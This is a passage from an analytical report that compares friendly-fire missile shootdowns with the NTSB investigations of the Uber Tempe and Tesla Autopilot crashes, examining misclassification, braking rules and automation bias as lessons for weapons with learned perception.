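Such mistakes have continued despite better networks and two more decades of experience. On December 22, 2024, the USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected safely, according to a Central Command statement in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A second missile narrowly missed another F/A-18 and fell into the sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Houthi movement in Yemen had been attacking the carrier group with drones and anti-ship missiles. The shootdown had several causes.

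The error again included a misidentification. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation, reports that a member of the carrier group's staff noticed markers for friendly aircraft on a track previously identified as an anti-ship cruise missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy relieved the Gettysburg's captain of his post the following month. Like the Patriot crews in Iraq, the Gettysburg's crew was defending against missiles while friendly aircraft flew nearby.

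### What applies to a trained classifier

Of the three classification errors, only the Tornado's is of much use to developers of learned perception systems. The Vincennes' computer was not used to identify the airliner, and the F/A-18's misclassification is unexplained. Developers who trained a neural network on the measurements that the Patriot software used for the Tornado could end up with a category as broad as the Patriot's, for example if their training data included missiles from all over the world but few friendly jets descending toward a base. The Tornado error is therefore a useful warning about the assumptions behind a training set, but developers could not use it to predict which aircraft their network would confuse with which missiles.

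The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns are evidence about how to interpret a missing signal. The crew of the Vincennes treated an unanswered radio warning as a sign of hostility, and the Patriot software did the same with an unanswered IFF query. How strongly a missing reply suggests an enemy depends on how many friendly aircraft also fail to reply. Suppose that 1% of friendly flights have a dead transponder and that enemy missiles never reply. With 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, 40 friendly flights would fail to reply for each missile. A learned classifier that used IFF replies as an input would have the same problem, and it could do worse than a written rule if every friendly aircraft in its training data had a working transponder.

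A lack of outside information is also a problem for any kind of classifier. A drone or missile battery that has lost its link to headquarters cannot receive warning that a friendly aircraft is due to pass, and a better neural network would not fix this. A second weapon with a copy of the same network would not provide an independent check either, because the two are likely to make similar mistakes about the same object.

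The investigations seem to support opposite conclusions about human control. The Vincennes's computer had correct data that the crew did not use, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a computer that was wrong. Neither case shows that people or machines are generally more reliable. In both, the people deciding whether to fire lacked a separate source of information that they had time to consult. A weapon with learned perception could put its operators in the same position if they see only the label it gives a target and have a minute to respond.

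That time pressure matters much less for some weapons. The crews in these cases believed that they or the people they were protecting were about to be attacked, so waiting seemed dangerous. A ship whose defenses used a trained classifier would face the same pressure. But a drone looking for parked tanks can often circle again or abandon the attack without anyone on its own side being hurt. The self-defense rules of 1988 and 2003 would not explain a decision by its makers to set it to strike on weak evidence.

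Enemy deception did not cause the shootdowns of 1988 or 2003, as neither Aegis nor Patriot faced an enemy trying to imitate an airliner or a friendly jet. But fear of deception affected how the Navy judged the Vincennes. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian transponder codes and followed civilian air routes, so Crowe gave little weight to Flight 655's position in an air corridor, where an attacker might fly too. The possibility of a trick made the airliner's genuine signals less useful as evidence that it was civilian.

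## The investigation of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

For the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, the NTSB published a timeline, in tenths of a second, of how Uber's software labeled her and where it predicted she would go. Nothing comparable is public for the two Patriot misclassifications. Investigators left one unexplained and described the other only in general terms.

Most of this record comes from Uber. The company gave investigators the data its automated driving system had logged and, at their request, played back the sensor output so they could build the timeline. Investigators checked the car's speed and movement against Volvo's built-in recorders, and the two sources agreed. Volvo's recorders held nothing about what Uber's software had detected, so investigators could not check the software's labels the same way. A senior Uber employee also belonged to the group that produced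 the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. But the labels are embarrassing to Uber, which is some reason to trust them.

### The last 5.6 seconds

Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right across a road with two through lanes, where two left-turn lanes began to form. The car was traveling at 44 mph in the right-hand through lane. When its radar first detected her, she was about 350 feet ahead of it and 10 feet from the median.

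| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary; outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
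| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other, meaning an unknown object | Stationary; partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane; fully in its path |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Unchanged |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software always predicted that the pedestrian would stay out of the car's way. It then treated her as a stationary object at the edge of the lane and planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency. Even then it predicted that she would ride along the car's lane rather than cross it, and it detected the danger only because she was already in front of the car.

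The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly for a planned right turn, not in response to her. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

### How a changed label erased her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and its goal, which was where objects of that kind usually go. The software normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane, but it assigned no goal to an object labeled "other". It also assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, though it might still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed if it kept labeling them a pedestrian.

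Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it had only her latest position to work from, which does not show direction or speed. It therefore predicted, at 4.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact, that she would not move.

The road's lane widths suggest that the pedestrian was walking at a little over 5 feet per second. Between 5.2 and 3.9 seconds before impact, she would have moved about 7 feet toward the car's lane. Extending that movement in a straight line puts her near the middle of the lane when the car arrives, whatever label the software gave her. But the software had changed her label at 4.2 seconds, so by 3.9 seconds it had only 0.3 seconds of her movement history, during which she had moved less than 2 feet.

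At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had kept the same label long enough to use some of the pedestrian's tracking history, but even then it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle usually would. The NTSB does not explain how the software weighed the goal it assigned to an object against the object's past movement, so it is unclear how much sideways movement would have overridden the wrong goal.

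### Whether the car could have stopped

The software defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or changing the braking force faster than 5 m/s³. An emergency triggered a one-second hold, called action suppression, during which the software checked the hazard and calculated another path, unless the operator took control first. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the car alerted its driver during this hold. According to the NTSB, the alarm sounded only when the hold ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

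After that second, the software calculated whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake fully just to make an impact less severe. But an emergency was by definition a situation that braking within the limits could not resolve, and at 43 mph the car would travel another 19 meters during the one-second suppression. Taken literally, the rules therefore allowed hard braking after suppression only if the danger had eased in the meantime, for example because a pedestrian had stepped back.

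The limits also determined when the car had to start braking. At 44 mph it was traveling at 19.7 meters per second. A car braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*:

19.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 meters

At its original speed, the car would cover that distance in 1.4 seconds. But the distance assumes full braking from the first instant. Because deceleration could increase by only 5 m/s³, it took 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². In that time the car would travel 25 meters and slow by only 4.9 meters per second. It would need another 16 meters to stop, for a total of 41 meters, or 2.1 seconds of travel at its original speed.

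| Braking from 44 mph | Distance needed to stop | Equivalent travel time at 44 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits) | 41 m | 2.1 s |
| 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ (the build-up limit Uber adopted later) | 31 m | 1.6 s |
| 7 m/s² at once | 28 m | 1.4 s |
| 9 m/s² at once (what police found the car could achieve on that road) | 21 m | 1.1 s |

To stop within Uber's braking limits, the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The software was then predicting that a bicycle would pass safely along the next lane, and it did not detect the emergency until 0.9 seconds later. By then the car was about 22 meters from Herzberg and needed to brake at about 8.4 m/s² to stop in time. That was more than Uber allowed but slightly less than the car could achieve, so immediate full braking might have stopped it just in time.

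When the one-second action suppression began, the car could no longer stop in time within Uber's braking limits, but the suppression did make the impact faster. By the same arithmetic, a car that began braking within those limits 1.2 seconds before the crash would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the faster build-up of braking that Uber later adopted, the speed would have been about 23 mph. Removing action suppression would have achieved little unless Uber also let the car brake more sharply.

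The sensors had supplied enough information to estimate the pedestrian's straight-line path 3.9 seconds before impact, which left 1.8 seconds before the car had to brake. The changing labels were also a reason for caution. The label had changed several times by 2.7 seconds before impact, when the car could still have stopped. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on autonomous vehicles with conflicting goals, argues that Uber's car lacked a robust strategy for resolving uncertain sensor data and that slowing down would probably have been safe, since there was no other traffic.

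Software can check for this kind of inconsistency. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes programs that compare the outputs of a car's perception components with one another and over time. The researchers tested these programs in a driving simulator on Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The programs detected failures early enough to stop the car in realistic scenarios and typically ran in under five milliseconds. But a car that slowed whenever a label changed might slow constantly, and the NTSB does not report how often Uber's labels changed for harmless objects.

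Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, its system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It could avoid her without stopping completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

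Volvo had an interest in the result of its simulation. The simulation also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it is better evidence about braking than about perception. Thatcham Research, a British organization, produced stronger evidence in a track test, using the same model of car at the same speed and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

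Later summaries often omit these details. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety, says that emergency braking "was disabled". Volvo's system was disabled, but Uber's own was active and followed rules that prevented it from helping.

### How far learned perception was to blame

Antonante and colleagues distinguish between failing to detect an object and detecting it but mislabeling it. The Tempe crash involved the second kind of failure, but it is harder to establish that a learned model produced the wrong labels. The NTSB mentions machine learning only in a general remark about how companies develop self-driving cars. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for accidents involving AI, states that Uber used machine-learning components both to classify objects and to predict their paths. That is plausible, but the NTSB reports cited in the paper do not identify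 which components had been trained on data.

The NTSB also gives two different explanations for why the software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian. In its account of the logged data, it says this was because she was away from a crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalkers. In its later analysis, it says the software could identify pedestrians but did not assign them jaywalking as a goal, and it attributes the wrong labels to the difficulty of identifying objects.

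Journalists mostly adopted the first explanation. IEEE Spectrum reported that the software could label people as pedestrians only if they were near a crosswalk. *Blind Spot*, a DeepLearning.AI article, says the model used nearness to a crosswalk as a feature for recognizing pedestrians. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) says more broadly that Uber had not programmed the car to recognize and react to jaywalkers.

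The second explanation fits better with the rest of the NTSB's account. Uber's software could predict the path of a person away from a crosswalk if it continuously labeled that person a pedestrian. This ability would have been pointless if the software could never apply the label there. Nearness to a crosswalk may still have influenced the label. If the first explanation is correct and an engineer wrote the restriction, even the missing pedestrian label was a failure of a hand-written rule.

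Neither explanation shows why the system kept changing its label for the pedestrian. Soon after the crash, IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* reported that most experts suspected a classification error, because a person pushing a bicycle with bags makes an unfamiliar shape in lidar data. This would be distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used. But the blog post *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system* argues that people walking bicycles are common and that Uber's cars should have encountered them very often in testing. Both arguments are guesses about training data that neither writer had seen.

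*Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018) reports tests of several object-recognition programs on an enhanced version of the released dashboard footage. Such tests can show little about Uber's software, because all the labels in the NTSB's timeline came from radar or lidar, and Herzberg is visible in the video for only about the last two seconds.

Systems from other developers, using different models, can also change an object's label while tracking it. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside system that changed objects' labels as its estimates of their size grew. The system gave 47 of 48 objects the right label for most of the time it tracked them. The exception was a cyclist riding straight toward the lidar, who looked as narrow as a pedestrian. The researchers suggest using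 an object's earlier labels to stabilize the current one.

The software in the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco also had unstable output. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), it followed her for more than 36 seconds, then lost continuous track of her two seconds before impact and classified and tracked her only intermittently after that. These cases suggest that developers should expect an object's label to change, but they don't show that Cruise's software discarded tracking history as Uber's did.

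There is less doubt about the rules for using the labels. Uber may have used a trained model to calculate paths, but the NTSB describes the loss of history and the missing goals as parts of the system's design, like the one-second hold and the braking limits.

If the classifier had labeled Herzberg a pedestrian throughout, the existing rules might well have predicted that she would cross. If the labels had kept changing but the software had kept her tracking history, it would at least have had several seconds of steady sideways movement as evidence against the wrong goals it assigned her. Either correction alone might have prevented the crash, so it makes little sense to call the crash simply a failure of learned perception.

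Uber later ran a simulation of the recorded crash with its software of September 2018. It reported that the new version labeled the victim a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path and began braking more than four seconds before impact. But Uber had changed both the labels and the rules by then, so the result does not show which correction mattered more. The NTSB also does not say whether Uber had used data from the crash to improve the classifier. If it had, success on the same crash would be much less impressive.

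The public record leaves out most of what an engineer would need to explain the wrong labels. It does not give the type of model, the confidence scores for each label, or details of the training data, such as how many people pushing bicycles it contained. If the classifier gave "vehicle" a score of 0.41 and "other" 0.39, slight noise in the lidar data could reverse their order, and averaging the scores over time would make the label steadier. But if each successive wrong label had a score of 0.95, averaging would help much less, and developers would need to find out why the scores were so high.

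A weapons developer can check a tracker for the flaw that the NTSB identified in Uber's. Nobody outside Uber knows what flaw in its classifier produced the labels, so the developer cannot check a target classifier for the same flaw. The developer can still test the classifier on partly hidden or unusual objects and record how often their labels change.

### Probable cause and Uber's changes

The NTSB attributes the crash primarily to the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It lists three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it attributes to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against their tendency to become complacent about automation. It also cites Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired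 by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing. The statement of probable cause does not mention the classifier.

Investigators found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the software's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. But they expected an experimental system to make mistakes, so they concentrated on the safeguards that should have kept those mistakes from killing anyone.

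There is strong evidence that the operator was distracted. Video from inside the car showed her looking down toward her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Records from the streaming service showed a television program playing on her account throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it.

It is less certain that an attentive driver would have avoided the crash. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. It calculated that the driver could have stopped in time by braking fully no later than 1.9 seconds after leaving the curve before the crash site, or about two seconds before impact. This estimate seems cautious, since a car braking at its physical limit could have started braking later and still stopped in time.

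The website Visual Expert agrees with most of the NTSB's report but concludes that some normal drivers would also have hit Herzberg. It argues that prosecutors should not have charged the operator. The best evidence about visibility comes from four days after the crash, when a police officer driving the same car at the same time of night could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. This does not settle the disagreement, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there. A driver at 44 mph would have had less time and no warning.

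The case against Uber's management holds regardless of how quickly a driver could react. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorized dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. Yet the company had not programmed its software to predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. It also knew that operators used their phones, having caught 18 of them by reviewing video in the 11 months to February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

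Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, but pedestrians were uncommon there, so those trips were little evidence of how the software would respond to a person crossing the road. The city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists near the site on one day after the crash, and a concert had probably raised the numbers.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then its software kept an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had removed action suppression and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of an impact. Volvo's own emergency braking system stayed on. The company also returned to two operators per car, installed cameras that sounded a chime when the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several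 seconds, and created a separate safety department.

Uber told the NTSB that removing action suppression had not led to more hard braking for false alarms. But by then Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 9 meters to stop from that speed and 28 meters from 44 mph, not counting the time the brakes take to build up. At these lower speeds the software could wait much longer before braking hard, so Uber's report is weak evidence about how often the car would have braked for false alarms on the road where Herzberg died.

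## Tesla collisions: perception and human supervision

Uber hired and trained an operator to catch its software's mistakes, whereas Tesla relies on its customers to do this. Tesla's driver assistance system, Autopilot, combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which follows the lane markings.

The NTSB investigated four crashes between 2016 and 2019 in which Autopilot was on. The driver died in three of them. The logs are strong evidence of how fast the cars were going and when they steered, but investigators depended on Tesla to explain much of what the vision software had done. Tesla has since changed its software and sensors, so the crashes cannot show how its current cars perform.

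### Two crossing trucks

On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Model S drove under the trailer of a truck that was turning left across the highway. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) covers the crash. New Equipment Digest reported that the driver, who died, had set the speed at 74 mph and had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. Neither he nor the car braked. According to the Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*, the NTSB found that Autopilot could not identify a truck crossing its path and that Tesla had not designed it to.

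Almost three years later, on March 1, 2019, a Model 3 drove under a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, and the car's driver also died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that he switched on cruise control at 69 mph 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds after that. The car detected no force from his hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, but it would not have warned him until about 25 seconds had passed.

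Tesla told investigators that the vision software had not consistently detected and tracked the truck, and that its detections never matched the radar's. The car's automatic emergency braking required the camera and radar to agree. This rule prevents some false alarms, but a miss by either sensor also prevents automatic braking. If each sensor independently missed one crossing truck in ten, both would detect 81 trucks in 100. Tesla also said it had not designed the emergency braking for crossing traffic or high speeds, so better detection alone might not have stopped the car.

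*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains the Williston crash differently, as a failure by Autopilot to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. That may have contributed, but it cannot explain the Delray Beach crash, which happened before dawn. Both crashes fit the NTSB's finding that Autopilot's design did not cover crossing traffic. The difference matters to a weapons developer because more training images might help a model that confuses a trailer with the sky, but they would not help if engineers had never intended the system to respond to the object.

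The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver at Delray Beach would have seen the truck in time. The margin was small, because another car passed in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash and the truck started across only after that. The Tesla was traveling at 69 mph and covered 123 meters in four seconds. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 m/s² would have needed about 114 meters to stop. But he did not have to stop completely, because the trailer would have cleared his lane if he had arrived about two seconds later.

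In both cases the NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the inattention of the car driver, who relied too much on the automation. It listed Autopilot's design, which let drivers stop paying attention, as a contributing factor. For Delray Beach it also listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads. According to the owner's manual, Autopilot was designed for limited-access highways without cross traffic, but the road had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. Tesla maintained that such limits do not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where it is safe to use.

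### The barrier in Mountain View

The driver who died in Mountain View, California, on the morning of March 23, 2018, already knew about the steering mistake that killed him. His Tesla Model X was following another car toward a gore, the widening triangle of pavement between a highway and an exit lane. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the crash from the car's logs. Autosteer turned left into the gore 5.9 seconds before impact. Two seconds later the car no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it began to accelerate from 62 mph toward the 75 mph the driver had set. It hit the barrier at the end of the gore at 71 mph without warning him or braking.

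The painted line on the gore's right side had faded. Tesla's engineers thought that the software had probably lost track of the lane briefly or followed the clearer line on the left. The sun was only six degrees to the left of the camera's direction, but investigators could not determine whether it had affected the software. On a later drive past the site at the same time of day, they noticed only minor glare and could see the lines. The collision warning and emergency braking did not respond because Tesla had designed them to recognize vehicles. The federal tests for such systems also used only vehicles as targets, at speeds up to 45 mph.

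Four days before the crash, the driver had texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The logs show the car steering left, apparently near the same gore, on that day and on February 27. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and corrected it within two seconds. On the day he died, a strategy game was open on his phone, which was using data at a rate typical of online play. For 43% of the last minute, the car detected no force on the wheel. It gave no warning, because on that type of road, behind another car, Autopilot allowed three minutes without hands, or more than three miles at 65 mph.

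The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because Autopilot, due to its limitations, steered into the gore and the driver didn't respond. It attributed the driver's failure to respond to distraction, probably by the game, and overreliance on Autopilot. It also blamed the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver.

Other drivers had misjudged the same gore. Collisions had damaged the cushion in front of the barrier at least 12 times since 2006. Eleven days before the Tesla crash, a Toyota Prius hit the cushion at over 75 mph, and its driver survived because the cushion absorbed the impact. The state had not repaired the cushion by the time the Tesla hit it, and the NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would probably have lived if it had been repaired.

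### Regulators, recalls and later software

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its first investigation of Autopilot after the Williston crash. The investigation covered 43,781 cars and closed in January 2017, according to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). NHTSA's *Investigation PE 16-007* reports no defects and no case in which the systems failed to perform as designed. Eight months later, the NTSB named Autopilot's design as a contributing cause of the same crash. The two findings are compatible because a system can work as designed and still encourage drivers to stop watching the road.

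NHTSA later moved closer to the NTSB's view. According to Kahn and colleagues, the agency examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot's design did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and sent them new software that had more prominent alerts and could suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues point out that the update came without training and that owners could ignore some of its safety features. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another investigation, which covered the update.

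In October 2024 NHTSA also began investigating Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still requires a driver to supervise it, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. These conditions test the cameras more directly than the NTSB's cases do, but four crashes cannot show how often the system fails in them.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami also divided the blame for a 2019 death in Key Largo, Florida, holding Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds. The driver had been looking for a dropped phone while Autopilot was on. The verdict does not show which part of the software failed.

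After the Mountain View crash, Tesla changed Autopilot to warn drivers immediately if it detected unusual lane lines while their hands were off the wheel. The NTSB did not know whether this change would have prevented the crash. In 2021 Tesla began leaving radar out of new cars. Those cars cannot require radar and camera to agree, but they also lack a second type of sensor to detect a truck that the cameras miss.

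### What the crashes show about perception

In the three fatal crashes, Tesla had not designed the emergency braking to respond to what the car hit, so only two failures clearly involve the vision software. The car tracked the truck unsteadily at Delray Beach and lost the lane at Mountain View. The unsteady tracking resembles the changing labels in Uber's car. Investigators did not identify the component responsible for either Tesla failure or for Uber's changing labels.

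The Mountain View crash adds evidence that the Tempe crash could not provide, because the car apparently made the same error at the same place at least three times in a month. The faded line and the road layout were still there each time. A classifier on a weapon could likewise repeat an error whenever the same scene recurred. Developers can find repeated errors more easily, but only if operators report each time they step in.

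Tesla's software made its perception failures worse by treating the road as empty and speeding up when it detected no vehicle ahead. In Culver City, California, in January 2018, a Tesla was following a vehicle that changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck. The Tesla sped up and hit the truck at 31 mph, only half a second after warning its driver. The software followed the same rule at Mountain View. Patriot's rules, by contrast, counted a missing IFF reply as a sign of an enemy. Engineers have to decide what a system should do when it detects nothing, regardless of how it classifies what it does detect.

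The nearest equivalent in a weapon is a drone that has locked on to a tank and continues its attack unless it detects a reason to stop. It may not react to an ambulance pulling up beside the tank, just as Tesla's braking did not react to a barrier. A drone that fails to find a tank usually does nothing, so this failure is much less dangerous to bystanders.

### Supervising a machine that usually works

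The NTSB's clearest finding is about the drivers. It cites research since the 1990s showing that people are poor at passively monitoring automation. It also concluded that force on the steering wheel is an ineffective measure of attention, because a hand on the wheel reveals little about where the driver is looking.

Soldiers have the same difficulty. After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defense center asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley (2017) recounts this in *Patriot Wars* and says the shootdowns did not surprise him. He had written a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automated air defense, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong.

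Hawley traces the problem to an automatic mode that Patriot's developers adapted from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked much lower down, where tracks were more ambiguous and misclassification was more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but in 1991 they needed it to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their apparent success made the Army trust the mode too much. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

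Success seems to have had a similar effect on some drivers. Kahn and colleagues report that before the Williston crash, Tesla's then president tested Autopilot and wrote that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. They call this tendency to rely too much on a machine "automation bias" and distinguish two forms. In an error of omission, which they illustrate with Tesla drivers, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, which they illustrate with Patriot crews, a person follows the machine's wrong instruction.

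The usual account of fading attention poorly explains the Delray Beach crash. The car stopped detecting the driver's hands about two seconds after Autosteer came on, too soon for him to have become bored. If he relied too much on Autopilot, he had probably learned to do so in the three months he had owned the car. The evidence that he was inattentive is also indirect. The NTSB inferred it mainly from his failure to brake or steer. The car can fail to detect hands resting on the wheel, his phone records show no call or texting, and his wife described him as vigilant when she had ridden with him.

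Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards to ensure that users understand what a system can and cannot do. The Mountain View driver knew that Autopilot could steer him toward the barrier, and he stopped watching anyway. Training may still help, but his case suggests that knowing about a fault doesn't protect someone who isn't watching. Hawley is more pessimistic and thinks that in many cases it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still supports highly automated defense against large missile attacks, which would overwhelm a crew working by hand.

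### How far drivers resemble missile crews

Differences between the two jobs affect what can carry over from one to the other. The table draws on the NTSB's reports, Hawley, and Kahn and colleagues.

| | Tesla driver | Patriot crew, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises | One person | A crew, under a battalion headquarters |
| Time to respond | About 6 seconds at Mountain View | About 1 minute for the Tornado |
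| Required training on the automation | None | Army training that relied on rote drills |
| Other source of information | The view through the windshield | Other units and headquarters, if in contact |
| If nobody acts | The car keeps driving | The system fires in automatic mode and holds fire in semi-automatic mode |

The most important difference is that a Tesla driver who looks through the windshield can see the truck, so the main problem is getting him to look. A Patriot operator watching the screen closely still sees a missile symbol when the system has misclassified an aircraft. Cameras that track the driver's eyes, like those Uber installed after the Tempe crash, could help keep drivers watching the road, but they would not help an operator recognize the misclassification. The Tesla crashes are therefore good evidence that people stop watching reliable machines, but poor evidence about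 whether an attentive crew can tell that a classification is wrong.

Autopilot continues unless the driver intervenes, so it is most like a Patriot in automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode a soldier has to approve each launch, so Patriot cannot fire just because the soldier is inattentive. But approval is a weak safeguard if the soldier simply agrees with the computer. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. In Hawley's view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

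Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown shows that a chain of command can also fail, even with more people and more time than a lone driver has. After the Tornado was lost, Patriot batteries began keeping their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired, and the missile's seeker found the jet.

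Hawley's account gives a technical cause that Central Command's public summary did not. It also conflicts with that summary, which says the batteries mistook the jet itself for a missile and the command center ordered the launch. Hawley spoke to the Army's investigators, which makes his version credible, but he published it 14 years later. If he is right, the extra check failed because the officer who was supposed to use it did not know, or forgot, which mode the batteries were in.

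Kahn and colleagues compare the Navy and the Army because their air-defense systems, Aegis and Patriot, can perform much the same functions automatically. The Navy relied more on human judgment, training its crews to question the equipment and make decisions themselves. Even so, the crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes misread correct data. Two services and a handful of accidents are not enough to show which policy is safer, particularly since the crews faced different threats.

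The crashes also can't show how often drivers fail to intervene. The Mountain View driver had corrected Autopilot on at least two earlier mornings, which nobody would have investigated if he had not later died. Hawley similarly says that his own field is good at predicting what kinds of error people will make but very weak at predicting when they will make them or how many they will make.

The Tesla crashes nevertheless strengthen the case that Hawley built from the Patriot record. Drivers on familiar roads, with their own safety at stake, also failed to catch the automation's mistakes, as did the paid operator in Tempe. Army training and the stress of war could explain the Patriot failures, but not these. The crashes cannot replace the Patriot record, because no driver had to decide whether a symbol on a screen was an enemy.

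Whether the Tesla collisions or the Patriot accidents are the better guide to a weapon with learned perception depends on what its operator can see. Someone watching a drone's video feed can check the software's label against the picture, much as a driver can look through the windshield, and may fail mainly by not looking. Someone who receives only a label and a location is closer to the Patriot operator.

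## Crash reports from whole fleets

The NTSB's investigations explain single crashes in detail, but a few investigations cannot show which failures are common. Reports from whole fleets cover hundreds of crashes, most too minor for a federal investigation. If a company also publishes how far its cars drove, researchers can calculate a crash rate. The reports can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. But each report contains much less detail than an NTSB file, so the cause of a crash is easy to misjudge.

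### The American reporting order

Since 2021 NHTSA has required certain companies to report crashes if driver assistance or an automated driving system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers, calls this the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles.

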